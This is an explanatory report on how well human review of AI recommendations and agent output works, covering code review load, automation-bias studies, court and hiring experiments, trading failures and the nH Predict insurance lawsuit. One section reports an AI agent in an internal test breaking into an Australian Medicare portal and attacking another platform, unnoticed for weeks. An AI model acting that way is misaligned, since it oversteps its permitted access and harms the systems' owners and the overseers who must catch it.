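AI probably did not cause the whole increase in output. The researchers' cautious main estimate is that it multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. But reviewers had to handle the whole increase, whatever its cause. The company's total volume rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer about doubled.

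The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while her approvals without comment roughly doubled. This would be expected if *H* is fixed and reviewers concentrate on some cases rather than reviewing everything a little less carefully. If each reviewer kept writing the same number of commented reviews, the changes in volume and staff should have cut the share of reviews with comments from 39% to about 19%, and it fell to about 21%. The comparison is rough, because a reviewer may read a change carefully and have nothing to say. Still, it looks more like a steady decline in *H*/*G* than a sudden collapse. Romanchuk and Bondar could reply that the company had not yet reached its threshold, but they never say where a threshold lies, so it is hard to see what finding of this kind would count against them.

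They also predict that adding automated checks will make human review less thorough, because a reviewer who is short of time will look at whether the checks passed before she looks at the code. The company's figures fit this prediction but can't confirm it, since volume and automated review rose together. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) provides some support, based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. Agent-written code was difficult to review, and some developers coped by treating passed tests as a guarantee that it was correct.

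He and colleagues found no sign, in the rates they could measure, that the thinner review did any damage. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers opened more bug fixes than usual, but they also opened more new features, and the difference was negligible. This is reasonable evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse. One could even conclude that much of the earlier review had been unnecessary.

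The rates can't support much more than that. The merge rate depends on the reviewers, so it will stay high if they become more lenient. A revert requires someone to notice a fault and decide to undo the change, so the revert rate misses undiscovered faults and code that works now but will be hard to maintain. Growth in volume can also hide an increase in reverts. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold, but their share fell because pull requests as a whole rose about 1.8-fold. None of these rates measures whether anyone at the company could explain a given change if a customer asked.

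The company is also unusual in having unlimited AI budgets and a public target. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports more mixed results from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Throughout the period, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The typical rate for AI-assisted pull requests was 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears after weighting by contributor. The decline in review is clearer among heavy users of automation, whom the paper calls "fleet operators". Their rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to about 40% counting only repositories that stayed active throughout.

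### Harm within minutes

A reviewer at the bank or at Cigna could have delayed a decision until she had time to review it. But in automated trading, the harm may be done before anyone understands what is happening. Romanchuk and Bondar mention high-frequency trading as an earlier case of automation outpacing human oversight.

The standard example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, which staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the two main US market regulators, investigated together. That afternoon, a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. As other firms' algorithms rapidly traded the contracts among themselves, volume rose, and the program sold faster. It finished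 in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points before recovering most of the loss.

People still dispute how much of this the one order caused. As the futures fell, the exchange's own software, not a trader or official, paused trading in them for five seconds, and prices then steadied. By the end of the episode, more than 20,000 trades in individual shares had gone through at prices at least 60% away from their earlier values. The exchanges later cancelled those trades, but not the sales made at prices just short of that threshold.

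Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC later found that a technician had installed new code on only seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers. On the eighth server, a setting meant for the new code activated a disused function, which sent out orders without registering that customers' orders were already complete. Knight's system sent millions of orders into the market while handling 212 customer orders.

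Speed alone does not explain Knight's loss, since 45 minutes is long enough to switch off a server. Staff intervened, but they misunderstood the fault and made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff did not generally read them. In Romanchuk and Bondar's terms, the staff had authority to stop the trading but not the capacity to understand it in time. Regulators have since relied more on automatic limits, such as circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far.

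### An act that nobody noticed for weeks

AI agents can also take actions that nobody has asked a reviewer to approve. In June 2026, an agent run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had assigned it to research medical spending in an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* takes its dates from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

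| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
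| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

The consequences seem to have been minor. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and what it did access included aggregate statistics and internal file names. The delays are more troubling, and they have different causes.

The volume of agent runs helps explain why OpenAI did not find the breach until August. Its staff discovered it in a retrospective review of what the company described as billions of runs, more than people could have read. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI began this review only after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was using AI models to help search about 50 petabytes of data for such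 incidents, which cost more than $500,000 a day. A company can raise *H* in this way, but the people in charge then depend on the models to select the incidents they see.

Machine speed had little to do with the 29 days or more between OpenAI's record and its email. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told the parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI should have informed those affected much sooner, even with partial information. OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and about a day and a half passed before anyone at the agency saw it.

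The government had not detected the intrusion. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. Australia's parliament could question OpenAI in public and threaten it with new laws only because the company had reported its own agent.

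## What human reviewers do with AI recommendations

Even if the bank hired the 29 reviewers it needs to give every application 12 minutes, they could still make its decisions worse. They might accept a recommendation that the file shows is wrong, which is known as automation bias, or reject one that was right.

People may defer too readily to an automated system because they assume it is more accurate than they are, a mistake known as automation bias. The EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, mentions this bias explicitly, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a system's advice when following it would have led to better decisions. They may do so because they want to stay in control or do not understand how the system reached its advice.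 The same team of reviewers can make both mistakes, overriding the model where it is accurate and deferring to it where it is not.

### When an override helps

If a model gets 900 of 1,000 recommendations right, a reviewer who overrides half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones will reject 50 wrong recommendations and 90 right ones, even though those rates sound like good judgment.

| | Model was right (900) | Model was wrong (100) |
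|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | 810 correct decisions | 50 errors remain |
| Reviewer overrides | 90 new errors | 50 errors corrected |

She ends up with 860 correct decisions, 40 fewer than if she had approved every recommendation unread. Suppose the model is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and she overrides a share *a* of its wrong recommendations and a share *b* of its right ones. She improves on the model only when *ea* is greater than (1 − *e*)*b*. If the error rate is 10%, she has to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. If it is 2%, she has to be more than 49 times as likely, so a more accurate model is harder to improve on.

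This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful approval, a reviewer who mostly corrects refusals may be worth having even though she lowers overall accuracy. Either way, to tell whether review is working, the bank has to know which overrides were correct, not just how many there were.

### Fair and unfair advice for 1,411 professionals

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, ran a three-step experiment to test how people who hire or lend for a living respond to AI advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

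First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to send back. These results determined who would have been a good hire or a good borrower.

The researchers then trained two kinds of AI system to predict the results. The "generic" kind used an applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" kind left out gender and nationality, which made it somewhat less accurate.

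In the summer of 2023, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in the two countries each chose between two applicants twelve times. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair system and a third had the generic one. Those with AI saw its grade for each characteristic and an overall grade for each applicant. The researchers told them beforehand whether relying on their system could lead them to discriminate. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

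The professionals mostly ignored the advice. Even when the two applicants' overall grades were as far apart as possible, the professionals picked the one with the better grade only about 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%. They followed the fair system no more often than the generic one. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the longer report on the experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, shows what the professionals lost by ignoring the advice.

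| Average result of the chosen applicants | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: units repaid on a loan of 100 | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| Lending: if they had followed the AI | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |
| Hiring: sums solved | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: if they had followed the AI | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than random selection, and AI advice did not help. The researchers conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The figures probably exaggerate how much the professionals lost by not following the advice, because the researchers trained and tested the systems on the same applicants, whereas a bank's model would have to assess new customers. Aversion is also hard to distinguish from a lack of interest in an unfamiliar online task.

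Although people ignored most of the advice, it still affected who got the job or the loan. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared. The generic system shifted choices towards men and made Italians less likely to succeed. According to the conference paper, the shift towards men was large enough to cause discrimination against women overall, but the detailed results in the longer report show this only among male professionals. The generic system could have these effects despite its weak influence because it always pushed in the same direction.

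The fair system did not remove the professionals' own biases either. Their preferences influenced their choices about as strongly with AI as without it, and German professionals remained biased against Italians even when the system took no account of nationality. Human oversight therefore failed with both systems, since people also did not filter out the discrimination in the generic one.

Overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, according to an EU Policy Lab account from 2024. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the JRC's short summary, is less clear on this point. It states that overseers were just as likely to follow advice whether or not the system was fair, which could be misread as meaning that they generally followed the AI's recommendations.

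The professionals' accounts of their own behaviour were also unreliable. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed its recommendations, and users of the fair system did not rate it as fairer than users of the generic system rated theirs. A company would probably learn little by asking its reviewers whether they defer to the model.

### What the professionals said about their employers

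The researchers also interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment for an hour each. Most liked using AI to process data, but they trusted it less to guide decisions, and least to judge soft qualities such as how someone came across in an interview. They thought they were better than the AI at assessing an individual case, though nothing in the experiment's results supports this. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right.

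When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, participants put the company first. A German participant asked whether he was supposed to take the candidate's perspective or the bank's, and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Participants saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it was part of company strategy.

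Thirteen volunteers can't show how common this attitude is. But better training in how AI works would not solve the problem this attitude raises, because these reviewers could recognise a discriminatory recommendation and still have a reason to approve it.

### Recruiters who did better with AI

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from working recruiters. It analyses 58,765 searches for job candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, a system recommended a list of candidates, and the recruiter could examine or skip the list before searching the database herself. The researchers measured fairness by whether equally qualified men and women had the same chance of selection. Recruiters working alone produced fairer lists than the AI, and recruiters who looked at the recommendations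 before doing their own search produced the fairest.

Kaya works for Jobindex. The recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, partly based on how difficult the vacancy seemed, so the vacancies where they used AI may have differed from the rest. The study covers which candidates recruiters viewed and contacted, but not which ones employers hired.

Still, differences in working conditions may explain some of the contrast with the JRC experiment. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters, whereas the JRC displayed gender and nationality for every applicant. The Danish recruiters could also add candidates the system had missed. Because their task was to improve a list, they could contribute more than someone choosing between two people whose details the AI had already graded.

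### Judges and risk scores

Judges in the United States have worked with algorithmic advice for years. When deciding whether to release a defendant before trial or what sentence to impose, many see a score that estimates the risk of another arrest or a missed court date. Most of these systems are simpler than the bank's model. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, adds up points for nine factors, much like a credit scorecard.

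Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on algorithmic scores. In a 2019 laboratory study by Green and Chen, people who received algorithmic advice predicted defendants' behaviour more accurately than people without it, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone. The advice also affected high-risk black and white defendants differently. In another 2019 experiment, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's.

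Laboratory participants are mostly lay people working from a tidy summary. The first randomised field trial instead studied judges, across 1,891 cases, and included the Public Safety Assessment in only some of their files. Judges who had the assessment followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but the researchers found no significant difference in how often judges released people who went on to reoffend or were too strict with people who did not.

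Judges agreed with the recommendations in 70% of cases, but they would have made many of the same decisions without the score. They weren't necessarily wrong to disagree in the other 30%. When researchers compared the recommendations with the decisions of judges working alone, the algorithm had the higher error rate and was needlessly harsh in imposing cash bail. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that following a different, more sophisticated algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%, so overriding that algorithm would probably be a worse idea than overriding the first.

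Researchers have also studied what judges respond to when they depart from the advice. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that a defendant's age, marital status and employment were linked to more lenient sentences than the algorithm implied, while black defendants received longer sentences than it implied. Angelova and colleagues found that a minority of the 62 judges they studied made better decisions than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose case files described aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial.

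Similarly, the bank's reviewer can add information the model doesn't have, such as when an applicant calls to explain a gap in earnings. But she can also give weight to an impression that has no bearing on repayment, and both would appear in the file as an exercise of judgment.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most, that judges override them frequently, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. Their review is not exhaustive, and most of the studies come from the United States. The conclusion also may not apply to companies, because judges have considerable independence, while an employee's manager may set performance targets that punish overrides.

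### Errors that assisted reviewers missed

The courts also provide a recent test of language models. When someone sued for a debt does not respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and a court employee checks whether the claim meets the legal requirements. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County handles up to 30,000 such requests a year from debt collectors, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the collector without using AI. In 4% of them, a major defect should have prevented the judgment, and in 10% the amount should have been lower.

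The researchers built an assistant that recommends whether a claim meets each of seven requirements and links to the passages that support its answer. They asked 66 law students to review cases and gave a randomly chosen group the assistant. On average across the requirements, assisted students were right 5.3 percentage points more often, and they took about a quarter less time. The table shows how often each group was right across its 204 reviews.

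| Requirement | Reviews with a defect | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and legal time limit | 32 | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance owed | 14 | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 6 | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 0 | 95% | 96% | 98% |
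| Sworn declaration | 0 | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Request matches the original complaint | 18 | 90% | 93% | 91% |

The difference between the last two columns measures what the students added as overseers. On six requirements they improved on the assistant by one to three points, so their good overrides slightly outnumbered their bad ones. On the seventh they did two points worse than the assistant. Worledge and colleagues found no statistically significant overall improvement over the assistant. Most of the benefit came from the AI correcting the students rather than the reverse.

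The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. In a few cases across the requirements, however, the assistant was wrong and the students who used it agreed with it, while students without it got the answer right. These cases are the study's clearest examples of automation bias, because other reviewers reached the correct answer from the same documents. Some defects also escaped both groups. Assisted students missed 7 of the 19 defects in the debtor's address, one more than students working alone, and each group missed three of the six defects in the record of ownership.

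The study design may have made the assistant look more useful than it was. If a student ran out of time, the website marked the remaining requirements as satisfied. Students without the assistant worked more slowly, so this rule may have made them miss more defects.

### Whether explanations help

A common response to automation bias is to show the reviewer why the system made its recommendation. But in several experiments summarised by Worledge and colleagues, highlighting the most important inputs or having a language model write out its reasons made people more likely to accept incorrect recommendations. An explanation can make a recommendation seem well founded without giving the reviewer a way to check it.

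Explanations appear to work better when they point to evidence the reviewer can check. Such explanations reduced over-reliance in some of the experiments that Worledge and colleagues cite. They also describe a study in which 206 law students read legal complaints with AI assistance. Highlighting relevant passages cut the students' time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, but AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality.

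The default-judgment study fits this pattern, since most of the largest time savings came on requirements that involved searching many pages for a particular fact. But every assisted student saw the citations, so the study can't separate their effect from that of the recommendations. The JRC experiment has the same limitation. All its AI users saw grades for each characteristic, which the researchers derived from a feature-attribution method, and no group saw the recommendation alone.

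In the credit example, a note that reads "irregular income" gives the reviewer little to check. If the note links to the three months when no salary arrived, she can see whether the claim is true and whether the applicant was on parental leave. A citation can therefore help her make a better decision, even though it doesn't help her explain the model's decision.

### Time, experience and repetition

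The law students had ten minutes for each case, while reviewers at the court had four, and the research assistants who prepared the correct answers took 14.1 minutes on average. Worledge and colleagues suggest that unassisted reviewers might miss more defects with less time, which would make the assistant more useful. But assisted reviewers would also have less time to open the citations, and the study did not vary the time limit. At Jobindex, recruiters who deliberated more produced fairer lists, though the vacancies they deliberated over more may have differed in other ways.

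Experience does not reliably protect against automation bias. Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua, who called the problem "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI, but with a higher-quality one they performed worse than inexperienced recruiters. They may have stopped paying attention once the system seemed good enough. If so, a company that improves its model may also weaken the review meant to catch the remaining errors.

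In Virginia, the influence of the algorithm's recommendations on sentencing declined over time. Worledge and colleagues observed their students for a single four-hour session and warn that either over-reliance or under-reliance could develop over months. They plan a year-long study at the court.

What people learn from repetition presumably depends on whether they find out when they were wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that lay people predicted reoffending fairly well in one experiment where they were told after each case whether they were right, and considerably worse in experiments without this feedback. A bank's reviewer gets feedback only on the applicants she approves, because refused applicants leave no repayment record. Since she eventually sees the losses from mistaken approvals but never finds out which refusals were mistaken, she could gradually learn to refuse more often.

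### Green's objection to oversight requirements

Ben Green, who ran the laboratory study with Chen, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that laws requiring human oversight can do harm. He writes that policymakers expect overseers to protect the public from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility, but the vast majority of research suggests that people can't do this reliably. The policies therefore create a false sense of security. An agency can justify adopting a flawed system by promising that a person will check its output, and the vendors and policymakers responsible for the system face less accountability when it causes harm.

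Green writes about government, but a company could make the same promise to a regulator or a customer. His second point also applies when reviewers are partly effective. If they catch half of the errors but everyone believes they catch nearly all of them, the company may deploy a system it would otherwise have rejected.

In a briefing on automated decisions, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, agrees with critics that simply adding a human reviewer is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes, and that organisations should not use one to deflect accountability. But it attributes many failures to poor implementation or a lack of control over the system. If so, organisations can change the conditions that make oversight fail. They can give reviewers evidence to check, information the model lacks, feedback on past decisions and the authority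 to reject its recommendations.

The research gives this reply some support. Some judges outperform the algorithm, apparently by using facts it doesn't have, and the Danish recruiters produced fairer lists than their recommendation system. The default-judgment study is weaker support than it first appears, because it mainly shows that AI can improve a human reviewer, while the dispute is about whether a human reviewer can catch an AI's errors. On that question, the students' one to three points are a modest success under favourable conditions.

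None of these experiments tests Green's claim about false security, which concerns the people who buy and approve a system rather than those who review its output. Even if the EDPS is right that oversight can work, Green's objection would still apply to a law that only requires a human reviewer, because such a law does not ensure that the reviewer has what she needs.

The JRC interviews brought out an additional problem for companies. A reviewer with enough time, information and authority might not use them to protect the affected person, as the reply to Green assumes she will. If she sees herself as representing the bank, she might correct a model that departs from the bank's policy, but she is unlikely to object when the policy itself is unfair to the applicant.

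## How targets and savings goals turn advice into decisions

A reviewer who sees herself as representing the bank will notice how the bank measures her work. Suppose her manager asks reviewers to overrule the model's recommendations in no more than 3% of cases. If the model is wrong about 100 of 1,000 applicants and she recognises every mistake, she can correct only 30 and has to leave the other 70 uncorrected, even though she formally has full authority to overrule the model.

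The best-known dispute over a target of this kind concerns nH Predict, a system that predicts how long older patients will need nursing care after leaving hospital. In a lawsuit, patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest US health insurer, used the system to cut off patients' care. The company says the system only helps staff and families plan.

### From a prediction to a denial

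Members of Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, can choose to receive it through a private insurer under a Medicare Advantage plan. A patient who leaves hospital but still needs daily nursing or therapy may go to a skilled nursing facility. The insurer decides whether to pay for the admission and, as the stay goes on, whether to keep paying. Since 2019, naviHealth has done much of this work for UnitedHealth's plans, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in 2020. UnitedHealth Group describes the process in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026).

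1. nH Predict compares the patient with similar past patients. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry, puts the database at about six million people.
2. The system estimates how many days she will stay, how much function she will regain, how much therapy she needs and where she is likely to go next.
3. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses these estimates to plan the discharge. They also help her choose the dates on which she will check whether the patient still needs the facility.
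4. On each of those dates, the coordinator collects records from the facility. She can authorise more days or refer the case to a medical director, but she cannot deny coverage.
5. The medical director, a physician, applies Medicare's rules. The patient must need skilled care every day, and it must be care that in practice only such a facility can provide. If she does not meet the rules, he ends the coverage.
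6. The patient can appeal. In the meantime, she may have to choose between leaving and paying for further days herself.

UnitedHealth says that only medical directors deny coverage, and that they never rely on nH Predict to do so. The company has about 122 medical directors and 2,000 coordinators, so most checks presumably end with a coordinator. These numbers don't show how long a medical director spends on each case, which would be better evidence of whether the review is nominal.

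### A target of 1%

In 2023, the health news site STAT published an investigation of nH Predict. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, STAT reported on internal documents in which managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs also cite STAT for their claim that the company disciplined and fired employees who did not follow the model. UnitedHealth calls the tool "a guide" and denies that it decides coverage. No court has yet ruled on what the target was or how managers enforced it.

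If the reports are right, the target was very tight. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Nobody could meet that for every patient, so the target makes more sense as an average across many stays. Suppose a coordinator has 50 patients, each predicted to stay 20 days. Their predicted stays total 1,000 days, and she may exceed that by ten. If one patient gets an infection and needs two more weeks, she misses her target unless other patients leave earlier than predicted.

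The coordinator would usually miss the target even if the model were right on average. Suppose half of such patients need 12 days and half need 28. The average is 20, as predicted, but the average for a group of 50 will vary by chance, typically by a little over a day, so she would land within 1% of the prediction only about one time in nine. For a company with 10,000 such patients, chance variation is much smaller, and the average would fall within 1% almost every time. The same target could therefore be a reasonable check on the model's accuracy across the company but a very bad standard for judging one coordinator's work.

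A target can also make a model look more accurate than it is. If coordinators work to match patients' stays to the model's predictions, the predictions will look accurate in the records. A new version trained on those records will learn to predict how long patients stayed under the target, which may be less time than they needed.

### Influence before the physician opens the file

Even if physicians decide without relying on nH Predict, as UnitedHealth states, the prediction could still affect who loses coverage. A coordinator chooses when to check on a patient and whether to refer her to a physician, and the prediction helps the coordinator choose the date. The physician would apply the same rules whatever the date, but sees only the cases that are referred. Suppose it is doubtful whether a patient needs daily skilled care between day 18 and day 25, after which she goes home. If the coordinator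 checks on day 20 and refers the case, a careful physician might reasonably end the coverage. If the next check is due on day 26, she will have gone home without a physician reviewing whether she still needed the care.

UnitedHealth reasonably replies that coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgment, and that Medicare requires periodic assessments anyway. A check also does no harm to a patient who clearly needs care, as long as the reviewers are competent, which would limit the prediction's influence to doubtful cases. But human judgment matters most in those cases, and a coordinator who is unsure whether to authorise more days or refer the patient would have a reason to refer if she were behind on her target. One test would be whether denials cluster around the predicted discharge date more than patients' conditions can explain.

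The evidence from denial rates is suggestive but hard to interpret. A US Senate investigation in October 2024 found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). UnitedHealth adopted the system together with naviHealth's coordinators, physicians and procedures, so it is unclear which of these caused the increase. Some of the extra denials may also have been correct. UnitedHealth points out that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control costs, and an insurer that had been paying for unnecessary stays would deny more requests once it checked them properly.

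### The Lokken lawsuit

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a Wisconsin man who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and another family sued in November 2023, and other patients and families joined later.

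In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because the federal Medicare Act takes precedence over them. He let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that the law implies in every contract. UnitedHealth's plan documents told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" made claim decisions, and the plaintiffs say the documents did not mention AI. A court can compare that promise with what the company did without deciding how many days of care anyone needed. The Cigna case over PxDx similarly narrowed to whether the insurer had carried out the review it promised.

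According to The Minnesota Star Tribune, none of the plaintiffs had completed Medicare's appeals process, which the law normally requires before a lawsuit. Tunheim waived the requirement because he found that the plaintiffs had suffered irreparable injury and that further appeals would be futile.

UnitedHealth then asked to limit the first stage of document disclosure to whether it had used nH Predict in place of physicians for the named plaintiffs. The court refused, and in March 2026 it ordered broader disclosure, including documents on what the developers wanted nH Predict to achieve, whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions, and how much UnitedHealth expected to save on care after hospital stays by buying naviHealth. The company also had to produce records on the pay, evaluation and discipline of coordinators and medical directors, and on the work of its internal AI Review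 Board.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota did not require UnitedHealth to disclose the source code, data or rules behind nH Predict, because it was not persuaded that they were relevant to a contract claim. This limit seems sensible in a dispute about a target, because an expert could learn from the code exactly how nH Predict arrived at 20 days, but not what happened to a coordinator whose patients stayed for 25.

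The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid for their insurance because the price included a human review that UnitedHealth did not provide. The plaintiffs do not need to show that each member lost necessary care to claim damages. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that on 1 September 2026 the court allowed UnitedHealth to change its answer to the complaint. UnitedHealth had asked to add the defence that courts should not second-guess prices a company has filed with a regulator.

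UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed three days later, denied nearly all of the allegations and noted that the court had not certified a class. The plaintiffs therefore could not yet represent anyone but themselves. Magistrate Judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for certification, with the case expected to be ready for trial in December 2027. Both dates may be extended, since she also asked the parties at the September hearing to propose extensions.

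### The "90% error rate"

The plaintiffs allege that the company reversed roughly 90% of the denials that patients appealed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Posts about the case often say that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time, a figure that HEALTH CARE un-covered traces to this allegation about appeals.

If patients appealed 0.2% of denials, they appealed two of every 1,000, and on average 1.8 of those appeals succeeded. These figures alone don't show how many of the other 998 denials were wrong, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from about 0.2% to nearly 100%.

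Patients also win most appeals against decisions made without nH Predict. According to the same newsletter, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of these denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. A success rate of 90% is therefore close to normal for the industry.

nH Predict predicts how many days of care a patient will need, so measuring its error would mean comparing its predictions with the days patients turned out to need. Even a reliable figure for wrong denials would not measure that error. If the coordinator ignores a prediction, it can be badly wrong without anyone losing coverage. Predictions that are right on average can still lead to wrong denials if the company treats an average as a limit.

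### What the inspector general counted

In June 2026, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) published better figures on a related question. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026) examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The report covered 19 insurers, which together had about 86% of all Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026), a medical association for nursing facility care.

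The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials. naviHealth, which handled half of all the requests, denied 14%, and insurers reversed 97% of its appealed denials. The table applies these rates to 1,000 requests. The naviHealth column assumes the same 18% appeal rate.

| For every 1,000 admission requests | All 19 insurers | naviHealth |
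|---|---|---|
| Denials | 120 | 140 |
| Denials that someone appealed | 22 | 25 |
| Denials that the insurer reversed | 21 | 24 |
| Denials that the insurer upheld | 1 | 1 |
| Denials that nobody appealed | 98 | 115 |

The 95% figure covers only the 22 of 120 denials that were appealed. Insurers wrongly denied 21 of every 1,000 requests if the other 98 denials were all correct, and 114 if those were wrong as often as the appealed ones.

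The truth probably lies between these extremes, because people don't choose at random whether to appeal. A patient is more likely to appeal if her doctor thinks the denial is plainly wrong, so appealed denials should be wrong more often than the rest. But some patients with strong cases don't appeal because they are too ill, have no relative to help them or can't wait in hospital for an answer. An insurer may also reverse a denial because the appeal included records missing from the original request, in which case the denial may have been reasonable at the time.

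Physicians would have to re-examine a random sample of the 98 to estimate how many were wrong. HHS OIG seems right to conclude only that insurers initially denied some patients medically necessary care, and that the denials nobody appealed are a cause for concern. The finding is still serious, because the insurers themselves reversed 95% of the denials that were appealed, so their first review is clearly not working well.

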